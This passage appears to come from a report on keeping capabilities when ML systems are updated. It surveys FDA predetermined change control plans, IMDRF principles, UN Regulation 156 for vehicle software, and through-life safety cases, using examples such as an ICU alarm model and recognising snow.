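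Losing a capability can also force a costly revalidation, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the developer may not have access to the data needed for one. These arguments are strong for vehicles and medical devices but weak for a photo album that confuses dressing rooms with closets.

For systems where each loss is serious, strict retention should probably be the default, and the developer should be able to override it openly. An exception is easiest to justify when waiting is dangerous, for example when an update closes a security hole or corrects a defect that is already injuring people. Even then, the developer should have tried to avoid the loss and should know its upper limit. Other measures, such as limiting the car's speed in snow, may reduce the harm. The exception also needs an end date and must not lower the reference for later updates, or the loss will become permanent.

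### What regulators and standards require

Some rules require a new version to keep performing well, while others mainly require the maker to document how it manages and checks its updates.

#### Medical software

In the United States, a maker generally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that follow an authorised *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts.

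Under the 2024 text, the maker's tests should show that the device still meets the specifications that a change wasn't meant to alter but might affect. If a change fails its criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

One of the hypothetical examples in the FDA guidance resembles model developmental safety with a tolerance. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to reduce false alarms. The maker has to show that false alarms fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of unstable episodes the software detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the maker can release it without a new submission. In another scenario, the retrained model can also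 predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan didn't cover it.

The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can generally no longer sell the device lawfully, and the FDA may seek a seizure or an injunction. The FDA can therefore enforce a promise to stay within a margin of the original device once that promise is part of the plan.

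The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), which works to align national rules, has published similar principles. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) calls for tests showing that changed software still meets the performance requirements of the authorised version, and for a mechanism to stop the release of changes that fail. The document itself creates no legal requirements.

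Meeting the earlier performance requirements is also a weaker condition than Definition 1. If the requirement is 85% sensitivity and the old version reaches 92%, a new version that reaches 86% still meets the requirement. The FDA's recommended comparison with earlier versions would reveal this drop, but whether the new version passes depends on the margin in the plan.

The rules for medical devices built on generative AI are less settled. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 FDA discussion paper that sets no current expectations but raises the possibility that makers will have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. A supplier's update to that model could weaken a device's existing capabilities even if its maker hasn't changed the device.

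#### Vehicle software

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers vehicle software updates and the systems that makers use to manage them. According to a summary by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), makers need quality control, a way of informing users, and processes to ensure that updates don't affect a vehicle's safety or certification. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes the assessment as based on audits. It names ISO 24089, a standard for software update engineering, as the closest match to the regulation.

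Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, says in a presentation that the regulation aims to ensure a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its *type approval*, the official finding that a vehicle design meets the applicable technical rules. The regulation therefore protects performance indirectly, through any minimums those rules set. For example, an updated car must still meet any minimum for braking. But if no rule sets a minimum for recognising snow, an update could lower the car's score on that task by a few points without affecting the approval, although the maker's own safety process should still examine the loss.

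Much of the remaining work is record-keeping. Regulators have amended the regulation since 2021, and an interpretation document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* discusses when makers must assign software identification numbers to the approvals they assess during an update. Such a number can help an inspector determine which software a car is running, but not whether the car recognises snow as well as before.

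#### Through-life safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case should accompany a system from early development to retirement. They argue that safety cases for the most capable AI models concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy and give too little attention to earlier decisions. They also warn of "paper safety", where the safety case merely confirms a decision the developer has already made.

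A safety case can allow a new model to do worse than the old one on some tasks, such as snow, if the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can also reject a model that has lost nothing if they discover a new hazard. But the safety argument has to hold for the version in service, and a retention test can help support it. Suppose a carmaker validated the old model with months of winter driving. If a paired test shows that the new model is at most 0.5 points worse on snow, the carmaker has a reason to rely on part of that evidence. It still has to examine the negative flips, because even a few new mistakes could all occur in the situation that the winter tests were meant to rule out.
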